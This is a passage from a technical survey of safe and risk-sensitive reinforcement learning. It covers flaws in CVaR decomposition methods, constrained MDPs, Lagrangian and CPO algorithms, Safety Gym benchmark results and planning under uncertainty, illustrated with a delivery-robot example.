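The weights w(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α, and the weighted probabilities must add up to 1. The opponent chooses how much to scale the probability of each next state, and the risk level in that state scales by the same factor.

This corrects the error the agent made at Y. The opponent makes Y ten times as likely, so the CVaR level at Y rises from 0.1 to 1. At level 1, CVaR equals the mean, so the agent takes the gamble.

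To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level inside the formula. This made the calculation an ordinary dynamic programme with one extra, bounded variable. Other researchers adopted the method widely, including for motion planning in automated vehicles. They believed it would find the best policy if the grid of risk levels was fine enough.

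*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that this is false. The 2015 method puts the choices in the wrong order. CVaR requires the agent to fix a policy first, and the opponent then chooses the worst weights for it. In the 2015 method, the opponent chooses first and the agent responds, which can only help the agent.

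A small example makes the difference visible. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 0.5. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, action 1 pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise, while action 2 pays nothing. Let q be the probability that the opponent gives to state 1, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The reweighted means are

action 1: the larger of 10 − 60q and 90q − 50

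action 2: 10 − 10q

If the agent commits to action 1, the opponent chooses q = 0.4 and the agent gets −14. If the agent commits to action 2, the opponent chooses q = 1 and the agent gets 0. The best CVaR is therefore 0. If the opponent has to commit first, the agent can pick whichever action is better at that q, and the lowest value the opponent can force is 4, at q = 0.6. The method returns 4, which no policy achieves.

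### A promise of 100 and a result of 0

An inflated value does little harm unless the method also chooses the wrong action, as it does in a second example from Hau and colleagues. The start and the risk level are the same as before, but state 2 now gives a reward of 200 and state 1 offers three actions. Action 1 gives a random reward, action 2 gives a reward of 0, and action 3 gives −100 or 400 with equal probability. Within state 1 alone, action 2 has the highest CVaR at risk levels below 0.5, and action 1 has the highest above 0.5. Action 3 is never the best there.

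Over the whole run, however, action 3 is the best choice. It returns −100 a quarter of the time, 400 a quarter of the time and 200 otherwise, so its CVaR is

(0.25 × (−100) + 0.25 × 200) / 0.5 = 50

The 2015 method calculates a CVaR of 100 and takes action 1 or action 2 in state 1, but the true CVaR is 0 for either action. For action 2, this is because half of all runs go through state 1 and have a return of 0.

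The result is 100 because, in the calculation, the agent can switch to action 1 in state 1 when the risk level there is above 0.5. Putting a probability above 0.5 on state 1 would raise the risk level above 0.5, so the opponent does best to stop at 0.5, where the mean of 0 and 200 is 100. If the agent always took action 2, the opponent would put all the probability on state 1 and bring the mean down to 0. A real agent following the resulting plan would keep taking action 2.

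A finer grid of risk levels does not fix the problem. Hau and colleagues show that the loss from choosing the wrong action has no upper limit, and that the problem can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1. They suggest that earlier researchers missed it because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. The running-total method is unaffected because it involves two maxima and no opponent.

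VaR does not have this problem because its formula contains a maximum over risk levels where CVaR's contains a minimum. The agent can therefore choose its policy and the risk levels in either order, which makes VaR easier to optimise step by step.

### Why the method fails

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to the evaluation of policies whose actions depend on the risk level. They define the evaluation gap as the value the method computes for such a policy minus its true CVaR, and prove that this gap is never negative, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. Because the method picks the policy with the highest computed value, it tends to favour policies whose CVaR it overestimates.

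The gap is zero only if someone can assign a risk level to every point of every run so that three conditions hold together:

- The level starts at α and ends at α times the weight that the true worst case gives to the run.
- At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by their probabilities, equals the current level.
- At each level, the policy really does prescribe the action that the agent took.

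In the example, the true worst case for action 2 consists entirely of runs through state 1. Their weight is 2, so the first two conditions require a level of 0.5 × 2 = 1 in state 1. But the policy takes action 2 only at levels up to 0.5 and takes action 1 at level 1, so no assignment satisfies all three conditions. A policy that does not depend on the risk level always meets the last condition, so the formula evaluates such policies correctly.

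In the same example, there is also no single policy, defined over states and risk levels, that is optimal for every starting α, although Chow and colleagues had hoped the method would provide one. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best actions in state 1 are 2, 3 and 1 respectively. The agent always arrives there with a level of exactly 0.5, so a single policy would have to prescribe three different actions for the same state and risk level.

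Godbout and Durand do not rule out tracking the risk level. In their example, the right policy is available to the search. It takes action 3 at levels of 0.5 and above and action 2 below, and its reported value and true CVaR are both 50. The search instead selects a policy with a false reported value of 100. They recommend looking for algorithms that optimize for one starting level, and leave open whether every policy that depends on past events has an equivalent with no gap between reported value and true CVaR.

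### Spreading the reward over the run

Doubts about the risk-level method have made the running total more attractive, but its size is not its only weakness. The agent receives no reward until the end of the run, so it is hard to tell which of its actions helped. In a task with no end, the agent never receives a reward. Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded value function that solves Bäuerle and Ott's equation is then zero everywhere, which rates all actions as equal. The correct solution is unbounded, and nothing leads an ordinary learning algorithm to it.

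Their remedy is to pay the agent at every step for the amount by which it reduces the shortfall:

new reward = max(x, 0) − max(x − r, 0)

Suppose the target is 20 and the agent collects 12, then 5, then 6. The amount it still needs falls from 20 to 8, then to 3, then below zero. The new rewards are 12, 5 and 3, because the agent needs only 3 of the last 6 units. For a positive target, the new rewards add up to the return or the target, whichever is smaller. This is the capped return that Mead and colleagues used, divided among the steps.

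The change doesn't alter the best policy, but it makes the value function bounded, and standard algorithms converge to it from any bounded starting point. The agent can also learn about many targets at once. After observing a reward, it can use simple arithmetic to compute the new x for every possible old x, so one step of experience updates the estimates for all of them. A single training run then provides policies for every α, as tracking the risk level was supposed to do, with only a search for the best starting target left.

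Muni and colleagues tested two versions on a grid where a robot must reach a goal. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and the robot sometimes moves in the wrong direction. One version was given the transition probabilities and the other learned from experience. With x discretized into 5,000 values, both had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy at small α, and the robot entered fewer craters as α fell. At an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, the robot began to take a longer, safer route.

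The guarantees are much weaker than this performance. If the grid values of x are Δ apart, the error in CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and rewards between −10 and 10, guaranteeing an error below 1 would require about two million grid values for each state. The experiments cover only a small grid world. A neural network could handle x without a grid, but the convergence proofs do not cover that case.

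Muni and colleagues report different limits for two other approaches from 2026. Kim and Min's method learns two functions, one for the value of the tail and one for its probability, but works only for a fixed number of steps. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz derive a new equation for the whole distribution of returns, but the reward still comes only at the end.

### Tasks without an end

Discounting keeps the return of an endless task finite, but it also lets a policy achieve a good CVaR by postponing accidents. For a robot that should work equally safely every day, the average reward per step is a more natural objective.

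Applying static CVaR to that average achieves little if good and bad steps keep alternating. For the earlier process, which loses 1 with probability 0.1 at each step, the CVaR of the average loss at α = 0.1 is about 0.28 over ten steps and 0.117 over a thousand. It approaches the mean of 0.1 as the run gets longer, because all long runs contain about the same share of losses.

Long-run CVaR instead considers the rewards of single steps and averages the worst fraction of them. Here it stays at a loss of 1 however long the process runs. It is also easier to optimise than the CVaR of a total return:

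long-run CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) × the long-run average of max(y − r, 0) }

For a fixed y, the shortfall depends only on the reward at the current step, so the agent can solve an ordinary average-reward problem without tracking a running total. However, the measure does not depend on the order of events, so ten losses in a row count the same as ten spread over a year. This makes it a poor guide for an owner who could survive the losses if they were spread out but not if they came in a row.

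The choice also depends on whether the agent can recover. If a robot has a 5 percent chance of breaking down permanently on its first day and otherwise works for years, the long-run average reward differs greatly between robots that break down and robots that don't. Static CVaR of the average then does not converge to the mean, because the tail includes the robots that broke down.

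## Constraints on cost

All the measures in the last three sections score the return, so a crash and a late delivery both count as lost reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) records harm separately, as a cost at each step, and limits the cost a policy may incur.

### A cost and a limit

The standard form is

maximise over π: E[G], subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of the steps, J_C(π) is the expected cost of the policy, and d is the limit. A policy that respects the limit is feasible. A problem can have several costs with separate limits, such as one for crashes and one for battery use.

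In the two-route problem, suppose a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the returns are unchanged. The limit on expected cost is 0.02. If the robot takes route B with probability p, its mean return is 8 + p and its expected cost is 0.05p. The limit allows p up to 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the best policy takes route B on 40 percent of trips and has a mean return of 8.4.

A company with a thousand robots can easily accept this policy. About 400 of them take route B, about 20 crash, and the total return is about 8,400. The owner of one robot has more reason to object, because the robot picks its route at random before each trip and has a 5 percent chance of crashing whenever it picks route B. The policy meets the limit when the crash probability is averaged over both routes, but exceeds it on the two trips in five that take route B.

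Kushwaha and colleagues write that the best policy may have to be random when a problem has multiple constraints. The two-route problem needs a random policy even though it has only one constraint.

Linear programming, which Mannor and Tsitsiklis used for variance, can also solve a small CMDP when the transition probabilities are known. In the route example, the programme has two variables, one for the share of trips on each route. An agent that must learn without knowing the transition probabilities needs other methods.

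### Seven forms of constraint

The limit on expected total cost is one of several possible constraints. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Akifumi Wachi, Xun Shen and Yanan Sui describe seven common forms. Three limit an average, one limits a probability, and three must hold with certainty. In the table, cₜ is the cost at step t.

| Kind of limit | What it limits | Condition |
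|---|---|---|
| Average | Total cost | E[sum of γᵗcₜ] ≤ d |
| Average | Steps spent in unsafe states | E[sum of γᵗ over unsafe steps] ≤ d |
| Average | Cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ for every t |
| Probability | Ever entering an unsafe state | P(any state is unsafe) ≤ d |
| Certainty | Total cost | P(sum of γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 |
| Certainty | Cost at each step, same limit throughout | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 for every t |
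| Certainty | Cost at each step, limit varies with time | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every t |

A limit that varies with time could represent a speed limit that changes along a road.

With a limit of 0.02, the first four forms all allow route B on 40 percent of trips in the two-route problem. They agree because the robot makes one decision and can crash only once. The last three forms rule out route B and reduce the return to 8. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints like these usually give more safety and less reward.

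Some of the forms are special cases of others. Limiting the number of unsafe steps is the same as limiting total cost when each unsafe step costs 1 and every other step costs 0. A constant per-step limit is a special case of a varying one. The remaining relations are less simple, and they matter because designers often replace the constraint they want with one that is easier to compute.

### What an average hides

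Suppose one policy costs 1 on every run, and another costs 100 on 1 percent of runs and nothing on the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both meet a limit of 1 on the average. The city may not mind which policy the robot uses if the cost is minutes of blocked pavement. But if the cost is litres of spilled acid, one spill of 100 litres may be far worse than a hundred spills of one litre.

A limit on the probability of harm avoids this problem when the designer can say which states are unsafe. It is difficult to optimise directly, however, because the event "at some point in the run" does not split into a sum over steps. Many researchers limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

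P(any state is unsafe) ≤ expected number of unsafe steps

Any policy that keeps the expected count below d therefore also keeps the probability below d, but a policy can meet the probability limit and still exceed the same limit on the count. Suppose a robot enters an icy yard with probability 0.05 and, once there, needs ten steps to get out. The expected number of unsafe steps is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A designer who limited this number to 0.05 would reject the policy even though it meets the intended limit on probability, and might end up with a much slower one.

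The two quantities are equal if the run ends on entry, as it does when route B leads to a crash. If the agent can leave the hazard, the designer can assign a cost to the first entry only, but the state must then record whether the agent has already entered.

Boole's inequality applies to an undiscounted count, so a limit on the discounted count may not keep the probability of entering an unsafe state below that limit. If a robot has a 0.05 probability of entering an unsafe state for a single step, 100 steps into the run, then at γ = 0.99 the expected discounted count is about 0.018. This meets a limit of 0.02, even though the probability is more than twice the limit.

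### From a total limit to a limit at each step

A designer can turn a limit on total cost into a per-step limit by tracking how much of the allowance is left. The remaining budget b starts at d and changes after each step:

bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − cₜ)/γ

Suppose a robot may spend at most 3 minutes of a trip on the pavement, and later minutes are not discounted. If it spends 1 minute there, then none, then 2, its budget falls from 3 to 2, stays at 2, and then falls to 0, so it must stay off the pavement for the rest of the trip. Because costs are never negative, a budget that falls below zero stays below zero. The total therefore stays within the limit exactly when no step costs more than the budget left at that step.

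The remaining cost budget has to be part of the state, just as the running total did for CVaR. *Saute RL* (2022) uses this budget to train agents that should keep their total cost within a limit on every run. The agent can then take more risk when it has budget left than when it has none.

Wachi and colleagues claim that the average forms convert in the same way, so a limit on expected total cost becomes a limit on the expected cost of each step. Their proof replaces the budget with its mean under the policy, which gives a correct inequality for any one policy. But this mean depends on the policy, whereas their definition of the per-step form uses fixed numbers dₜ.

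In a two-step example, a robot can at each step either act safely at no cost or take a shortcut with a 10 percent chance of a cost of 1. The limit on expected total cost is 0.1, so the robot may take the shortcut at either step but not at both. Fixed per-step limits cannot reproduce this constraint. Each limit must be at least 0.1 to permit the shortcut at either step, but the limits then also permit it at both, for an expected total cost of 0.2.

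The survey's conversion sets the limit for the second step to 0.1 if the policy avoided the first shortcut and to 0 if the policy took it. A designer could not set these limits without already knowing the policy. The survey's theorem that the per-step average form covers the total form therefore does not hold under the survey's own definitions.

Fixed numbers would also fail for constraints that must hold with certainty, but in that case the robot can calculate its remaining budget from the costs it has already incurred, and adding this budget to the state makes the conversion valid. The robot cannot observe the mean budget mid-trip, because that budget is an average over all the runs a policy could produce.

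### The Lagrangian method

The most widely used algorithms for CMDPs turn the limit into a price. They introduce a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and work with

L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

For the two routes, this is 8 + p − λ(0.05p − 0.02). The best choice is route B when λ is below 20 and route A when it is above 20. At λ = 20 the terms containing p cancel, so every mixture scores 8.4. The robot then loses 10 in reward and 20 in penalty for a crash. The total, −30, is also the crash reward at which the two routes broke even in the first section.

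The multiplier also measures how much return the owner would gain by relaxing the limit. Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.03 crashes per trip would let the robot take route B on 60 percent of trips and increase its return from 8.4 to 8.6. That is a gain of 0.2 for an extra 0.01 crashes per trip, or 20 per extra crash.

Since the right λ is unknown at the start, the algorithm learns it along with the policy:

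1. Choose a starting λ, often 0.
2. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost.
3. Improve the policy using the reward r − λc at each step.
4. Replace λ with λ + η(J_C − d), or with 0 if the result is negative, where η is a step size.
5. Return to the second step.

Suppose η is 100 and the robot finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. At λ = 0 it takes route B, whose cost exceeds the limit by 0.03, so λ rises by 3. After seven such rounds λ is 21 and the robot switches to route A. The cost is now 0.02 below the limit, so λ falls by 2 and the robot switches back. From then on λ moves between 18 and 23, and the robot takes route B in two rounds out of five.

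Averaged over many rounds, this is the correct 40 percent, but in each round the robot uses only one route, so the final policy is wrong whenever training stops. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which can reduce the swings. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates its value estimates fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that the policy can adjust to each change in λ.

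A Lagrangian method can also adjust its multiplier too late. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. Under a Lagrangian method, the robot stayed approximately within the cost limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then jumped because the multiplier that had been enough for a slow robot was too low for a fast one. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could substantially reduce their reward.

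One remedy is to update λ with a PID controller, a method from control engineering. The ordinary update accumulates past violations, so λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. A PID controller also responds to the size of the present violation and to how fast it is changing, so it can lower λ before the cost falls too far below the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that act on the cost. It shows that the ordinary and PID updates are, in form, special cases of its own, and it reports smaller oscillations in tests that were all simulations.

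### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every policy near the limit during training, including the early ones. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of correcting the old one. It also keeps each new policy close to the last one, where CPO's predictions are most reliable.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and Δ the proposed change to them. Each update works as follows:

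1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cost J_C, the direction g in which the return rises fastest, and the direction b in which the cost rises fastest.
2. Find the Δ with the largest predicted gain g·Δ for which the predicted cost J_C + b·Δ is at most d and the new policy stays within a distance δ of the old one.
3. If no such change exists, take a step that only reduces the cost.
4. Check the proposed policy against the data already collected, and shorten the step until the estimates satisfy both conditions.

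The distance in step 2 is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities differ between two policies. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, CPO predicts a new policy's results using only runs of the old one. The predictions match the true return and its slope at the old policy, and become less reliable as the new policy differs more from the old one.

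In the two-route problem, a robot that starts with p = 0.1 would raise p a little at each update and stop at 0.4. If it started at 0.6, it would first take recovery steps to lower the cost. The predictions are exact here because the cost is a linear function of p, but it is not a linear function of a neural network's parameters.

For the ideal version of the update, Achiam and colleagues prove that

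J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, that results from using the new policy for one step. The bound is very loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows a cost of 140 above the limit. If each step costs at most 1, no policy could have a discounted cost above 100, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing.

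CPO performed better in experiments than this bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues found that it kept the cost close to the limit in every task, while the Lagrangian method often went above or below it. For a safety margin, they also increased the cost by a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state, and in most tasks they measured success against this larger cost.

### Limits on the tail of the cost

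A designer who worries about rare, expensive runs can limit the CVaR of the cost instead of its mean. Let C be the total cost of a run. Since high costs are bad, the tail is now the upper one, and the constraint is

CVaR_α(C) = min over y of { y + (1/α) × E[max(C − y, 0)] } ≤ d

The two earlier policies both have an expected cost of 1. At α = 0.1, the policy that always costs 1 has a CVaR of 1, and the one that costs 100 on 1 percent of runs has a CVaR of 10. Only the first policy satisfies a CVaR limit of 5.

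For the two routes, a CVaR limit adds little to a limit on the mean. The probability of a crash is below α = 0.1 and all crashes have the same cost, so the CVaR is ten times the mean, and a CVaR limit of 0.2 leads to the same policy as a mean limit of 0.02. A CVaR limit becomes useful when harms vary in size.

The agent can learn under this constraint using the Lagrangian method, with y as one more quantity to adjust. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy, moving y towards the value that minimises the expression, and raising or lowering λ. As with the CVaR of the return, the state generally has to include a running total. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that suitable penalties on runs with high cost are equivalent to CVaR limits, although the level of the limit depends on the size of the penalty.

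*Saute RL* compared several methods on a simulated car that drives past hazards to a goal. The next table gives the task reward, the mean cost, and the costs that 10 percent and 1 percent of runs reached or exceeded.

| Method | Task reward | Mean cost | Highest 10% of runs | Highest 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
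| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO's mean cost of 16.75 would comply with a limit of 25, but a tenth of its runs had costs of at least 53. The PID version had the lowest mean cost of the three methods that limit an average, but its worst runs had the highest costs in the table. The CVaR method removed most of the high-cost tail and earned about 7 percent less reward than CPO. The inventors of the last method in the table reported these figures and measured the costs during training, so an independent test of finished policies could give a different ranking.

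### Measured costs on Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers usually compare constrained methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI, or on its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In Safety Gym, according to Gu and colleagues, simple robots called Point, Car and Doggo move across a plane to a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds these tasks with more robots and obstacles. It also adds velocity tasks, in which a robot earns more reward by running faster but incurs a cost above a set speed.

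The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per run. The next table converts some of Ji and colleagues' results to that scale. PPO is a standard algorithm that ignores the cost, and the table gives the other methods' rewards as fractions of PPO's.

| Task | PPO: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | PID Lagrangian: reward, cost | CPO: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 48 | 0.47, 38 | 0.31, 26 | 0.78, 28 |
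| Car, reach goals | 60 | 0.43, 10 | 0.03, 62 | 0.78, 41 |
| Car, press buttons | 402 | 0.01, 12 | −0.10, 10 | 0.08, 44 |
| Ant, run forwards | 958 | 0.54, 6 | 0.51, 10 | 0.52, 14 |
| Humanoid, run forwards | 961 | 0.72, 19 | 0.73, 0 | 0.71, 0 |

The velocity tasks are easier. All three constrained methods cut the cost from over 900 to below 25 while keeping at least half of the reward. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms stayed within the limit on these tasks. Each algorithm's average over the six velocity tasks was within the limit, but another Lagrangian method, based on TRPO, exceeded it on the humanoid task, with a cost of about 60.

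Navigation is much harder. Across the 20 navigation tasks, the final average cost was within the limit on 14 tasks for PPO-Lagrangian, 9 for the PID version and 8 for CPO. Some of these successes mean little because the robot did hardly any of the task, and an agent can satisfy most limits by standing still. In the button task, for example, the PPO-Lagrangian car kept its cost to 12 but earned 1 percent of PPO's reward.

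These counts make the case for PID control less clear. Ji and colleagues found that it reduced the time training spent far above the limit, compared with the ordinary Lagrangian method, but it did worse on final costs in navigation. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the two methods, even after considerable tuning. PID control may smooth training without making the final policy safer.

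The ranking of methods can also depend on which implementation the researchers ran. Ji and colleagues' version of CPO had a cost of 44 on the car's button task. The older version that OpenAI released with Safety Gym had a cost of 91 on the same task but earned four times as much reward.

More recent comparisons test stricter limits. *SGPC* (2026) uses limits of 25, 15 and 5 on eight tasks, with five training runs each. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to 0 and reports how often a run is completely safe, which is more relevant to a robot's owner than an average cost of 25. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), lowering the limit from 25 to 0 left Lagrangian methods unable to earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The update rule probably contributes too, because expected cost cannot be negative, so under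 a limit of zero λ can rise but never fall.

*SHAPO* (2026) also examined the distribution of costs. It modifies existing algorithms to explore more cautiously. On two walking robots, the original and modified algorithms both reduced the average cost, but only the modified ones consistently reduced the cost of the worst runs. This agrees with the *Saute RL* table, in which methods that limit the mean left the tail almost unchanged.

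### Could a fixed penalty do the same?

The Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. Choosing λ once and then using an ordinary algorithm on this penalized reward fails in the two-route problem for every λ. Below 20 the robot always takes route B, and above 20 it always takes route A. At exactly 20, the 40 percent mixture scores the same as every other policy, including those that break the limit.

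*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that choosing the right λ is enough to solve a CMDP. Fixing λ gives an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but some CMDPs can be solved only by a policy that does. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives another small example, in which the best policy has to choose one action with probability two thirds. *ReLOAD* allows an exception for extremely strict or loose limits, since either the cost or the reward then dominates. For example, an owner who wants no crashes can set a very large penalty.

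*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) extends the argument to deep learning in general. One example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. With a fixed penalty, the minimum jumps from one end of the interval to the other as the coefficient passes 1, and is never in between. The paper also raises practical objections to penalties. A coefficient has no natural unit, and finding a usable one for a network that had to be 50% sparse took seven full training runs.

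Experiments in reinforcement learning show the same difficulty. In Achiam and colleagues' circle task, a four-legged robot ignored the limit when the coefficient was 1 and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the largest penalty that kept at least three quarters of the unpenalised return was 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in another two. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent had to avoid lava. When the researchers added the penalty directly to the reward, even the smallest weight they tried, 0.01, cut visits to the lava almost to the minimum, so they could not trade a few visits for more success.

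A different kind of penalty does work in the two-route problem. Instead of charging for every crash, the designer can charge only for the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit:

8 + p − ρ × max(0.05p − 0.02, 0)

For any ρ above 20 the maximum is at p = 0.4, so the designer only has to choose a large enough ρ. *CSPO* (2026) notes that this exact result requires a penalty with a sharp corner and some technical conditions. With a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, the solution reaches the limit only as ρ grows without bound. At ρ = 1,000 the robot would still take route B on 60 percent of trips. Large coefficients also make learning noisy and can make the agent too cautious. Because the penalty depends on an average over many runs, the agent cannot receive it as a reward at each step.

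A fixed penalty can also guarantee that a probability stays below a limit, if the designer accepts a lower return. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* penalises only runs whose total cost reaches a threshold, and derives a coefficient that keeps the probability of such runs below α. For the two routes with α = 0.02, the coefficient is (9 − 8)/0.02 = 50. The robot then always takes route A, which is safe but earns 0.4 less return than the limit allows.

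Penalties remain a sensible choice for soft preferences, as Ramirez and colleagues concede. An owner who would accept one crash in exchange for 20 units of return does not need a limit. Constrained methods also need tuning, since their results depend on the multiplier's starting value and step size. The main difference is that a bad penalty makes the agent solve the wrong problem, while a bad step size only worsens the solution.

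### Who sets the limit

A CMDP takes the limit d as given, and the algorithm does not check whether it is a good one. For the delivery robot, a limit of 0.02 crashes per trip means about 20 crashes in a thousand trips. The owner can compare that with a repair budget, and a city council can decide whether to allow it on the city's streets. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is an advantage of constraints over penalties. Other people can check a stated limit against results and object to it, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

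This argument depends on the limit having a meaning outside the simulation. The limit of 25 in Safety Gym is a convention for comparing algorithms, and meeting it does not show that a policy is safe enough for any particular use. The choice of cost matters as much as the choice of limit. If a collision with a wall and a collision with a child both have a cost of 1, the agent can exchange one for the other and stay within the limit. Separate costs with separate limits prevent this.

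A limit can also be impossible to meet. If both routes were icy and even the safer one had a crash probability of 0.03, no policy would satisfy a limit of 0.02, and a Lagrangian algorithm would raise λ indefinitely. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one feasible policy exists. In practice, a designer may not discover that there is no feasible policy until training fails, and then has to change the limit, change the robot or cancel the service.

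### Safety during training

Most constrained methods aim to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but may break the limit during training. The Lagrangian robot in the earlier example took route B for seven rounds before its multiplier λ was high enough to stop it. The method relies on these violations, because λ starts at zero and rises only when the measured cost is above the limit. The violations are harmless in a simulator, but each one could be a crash on a real street.

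Of the algorithms surveyed by Wachi and colleagues that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training. Five others are guaranteed to be safe only after convergence, and the rest, including CPO and the standard Lagrangian methods, have neither guarantee. Wachi and colleagues give CPO less credit than Achiam and colleagues do, probably because the bound given by Achiam and colleagues applies to the ideal update, which the working algorithm only approximates.

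An average is also hard to enforce early because the agent has to measure it, and a short record without crashes, like the ten trips on route B, proves little. Better evidence requires more trips, some of which will end in crashes.

Guarantees during training are much more common for constraints that must hold at every step. Of the eight algorithms the survey lists for the version with a fixed limit, seven have such a guarantee. These methods can reject a dangerous action before the agent takes it, often with a barrier function or another tool from control theory. They need a model of the robot, a set of states known to be safe, or assumptions about how quickly danger can change from one state to the next. An agent can also learn offline from a fixed set of past data, so it takes no actions during training and cannot crash. It may still crash once it is driving if the data didn't cover the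 conditions it meets on the road.

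## Risk from incomplete knowledge

A limit of 0.02 crashes per trip is little use if the owner does not know how often the robot crashes. The measures in the earlier sections need probabilities, and a robot that has never driven route B has no data to estimate them from. The mapping study calls this kind of danger an exploration risk.

Without outside knowledge, an agent may have to visit a dangerous state many times before learning to avoid it. García and Fernández cite a method by Geibel and Wysotzki that lowers a policy's score according to its probability of ending in an error state. The agent learns this probability by trial and error, and few owners could tolerate the repeated failures if the error state is a helicopter crash or a bankruptcy.

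### How many safe runs are enough

If each run has an independent crash probability p, the chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the crash rate is below 1 percent, the owner needs a crash-free record that a robot with a 1 percent rate would achieve no more than 5 percent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The owner therefore needs 299 crash-free runs. If one run ends in a crash, the owner needs 473 runs in total to make the same claim. To claim a crash rate below 0.1 percent, the owner needs about 3,000 crash-free runs. The ten crash-free trips on route B in the first section rule out only crash rates above about 26 percent.

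The calculation assumes that the policy and the conditions stay the same. Three hundred trips in summer don't show how safe the robot is on ice. A learning robot also keeps changing its policy, so its early trips are evidence about policies it no longer uses.

At the true crash rate of 5 percent, 300 trips on route B would also cause about 15 crashes. Researchers therefore try to supply some of the missing knowledge in other ways.

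| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MDP | A set of plausible models | A minimum mean return | The true model is outside the set |
| Penalty for ignorance | A belief about which models are likely | Nothing, but it favours familiar situations | The likely models agree and are wrong |
| Certified safe states | A safe starting area and a limit on how fast danger changes | A high probability of never entering an unsafe state | Danger changes faster than the limit |
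| Returnability | A belief about models and a home state | A minimum probability of getting home | The belief is wrong, or the harm does not prevent a return |
| Teacher or demonstrations | Advice or examples | Usually nothing | The agent leaves the situations they cover |
| Fallback policy | A cautious policy and a reliable estimate of ignorance | A high probability that expected cost stays within the limit during training | The fallback is unsafe or the estimate is too confident |
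| Offline learning | Records of past actions | No new harm during training | The policy takes actions that the records lack |

### Planning for the worst plausible model

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection 𝒫 of plausible ones, and the agent solves

maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of E[G], where P gives the transition probabilities

Suppose the designer uses the 95 percent confidence limit to set the range of plausible crash rates. After ten crash-free trips on route B, the highest plausible rate is 26 percent. The mean return at that rate is 10 − 20 × 0.26 = 4.8, so the robot takes route A. It would need 29 crash-free trips to bring the highest plausible rate below 10 percent and make route B the better choice.

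But a robot on route A collects no further evidence about route B, so it will never complete those 29 trips. A robust MDP limits the harm that incomplete knowledge can cause, but it doesn't add to that knowledge. The designer therefore has to narrow the range with data from elsewhere, such as a simulator or other robots.

For complex environments, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe an approximate method that trains two policies in turn. One controls the agent, and the other changes the environment's parameters to reduce the agent's return. Keeping the two policies' abilities in balance is difficult.

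### Separating ignorance from chance

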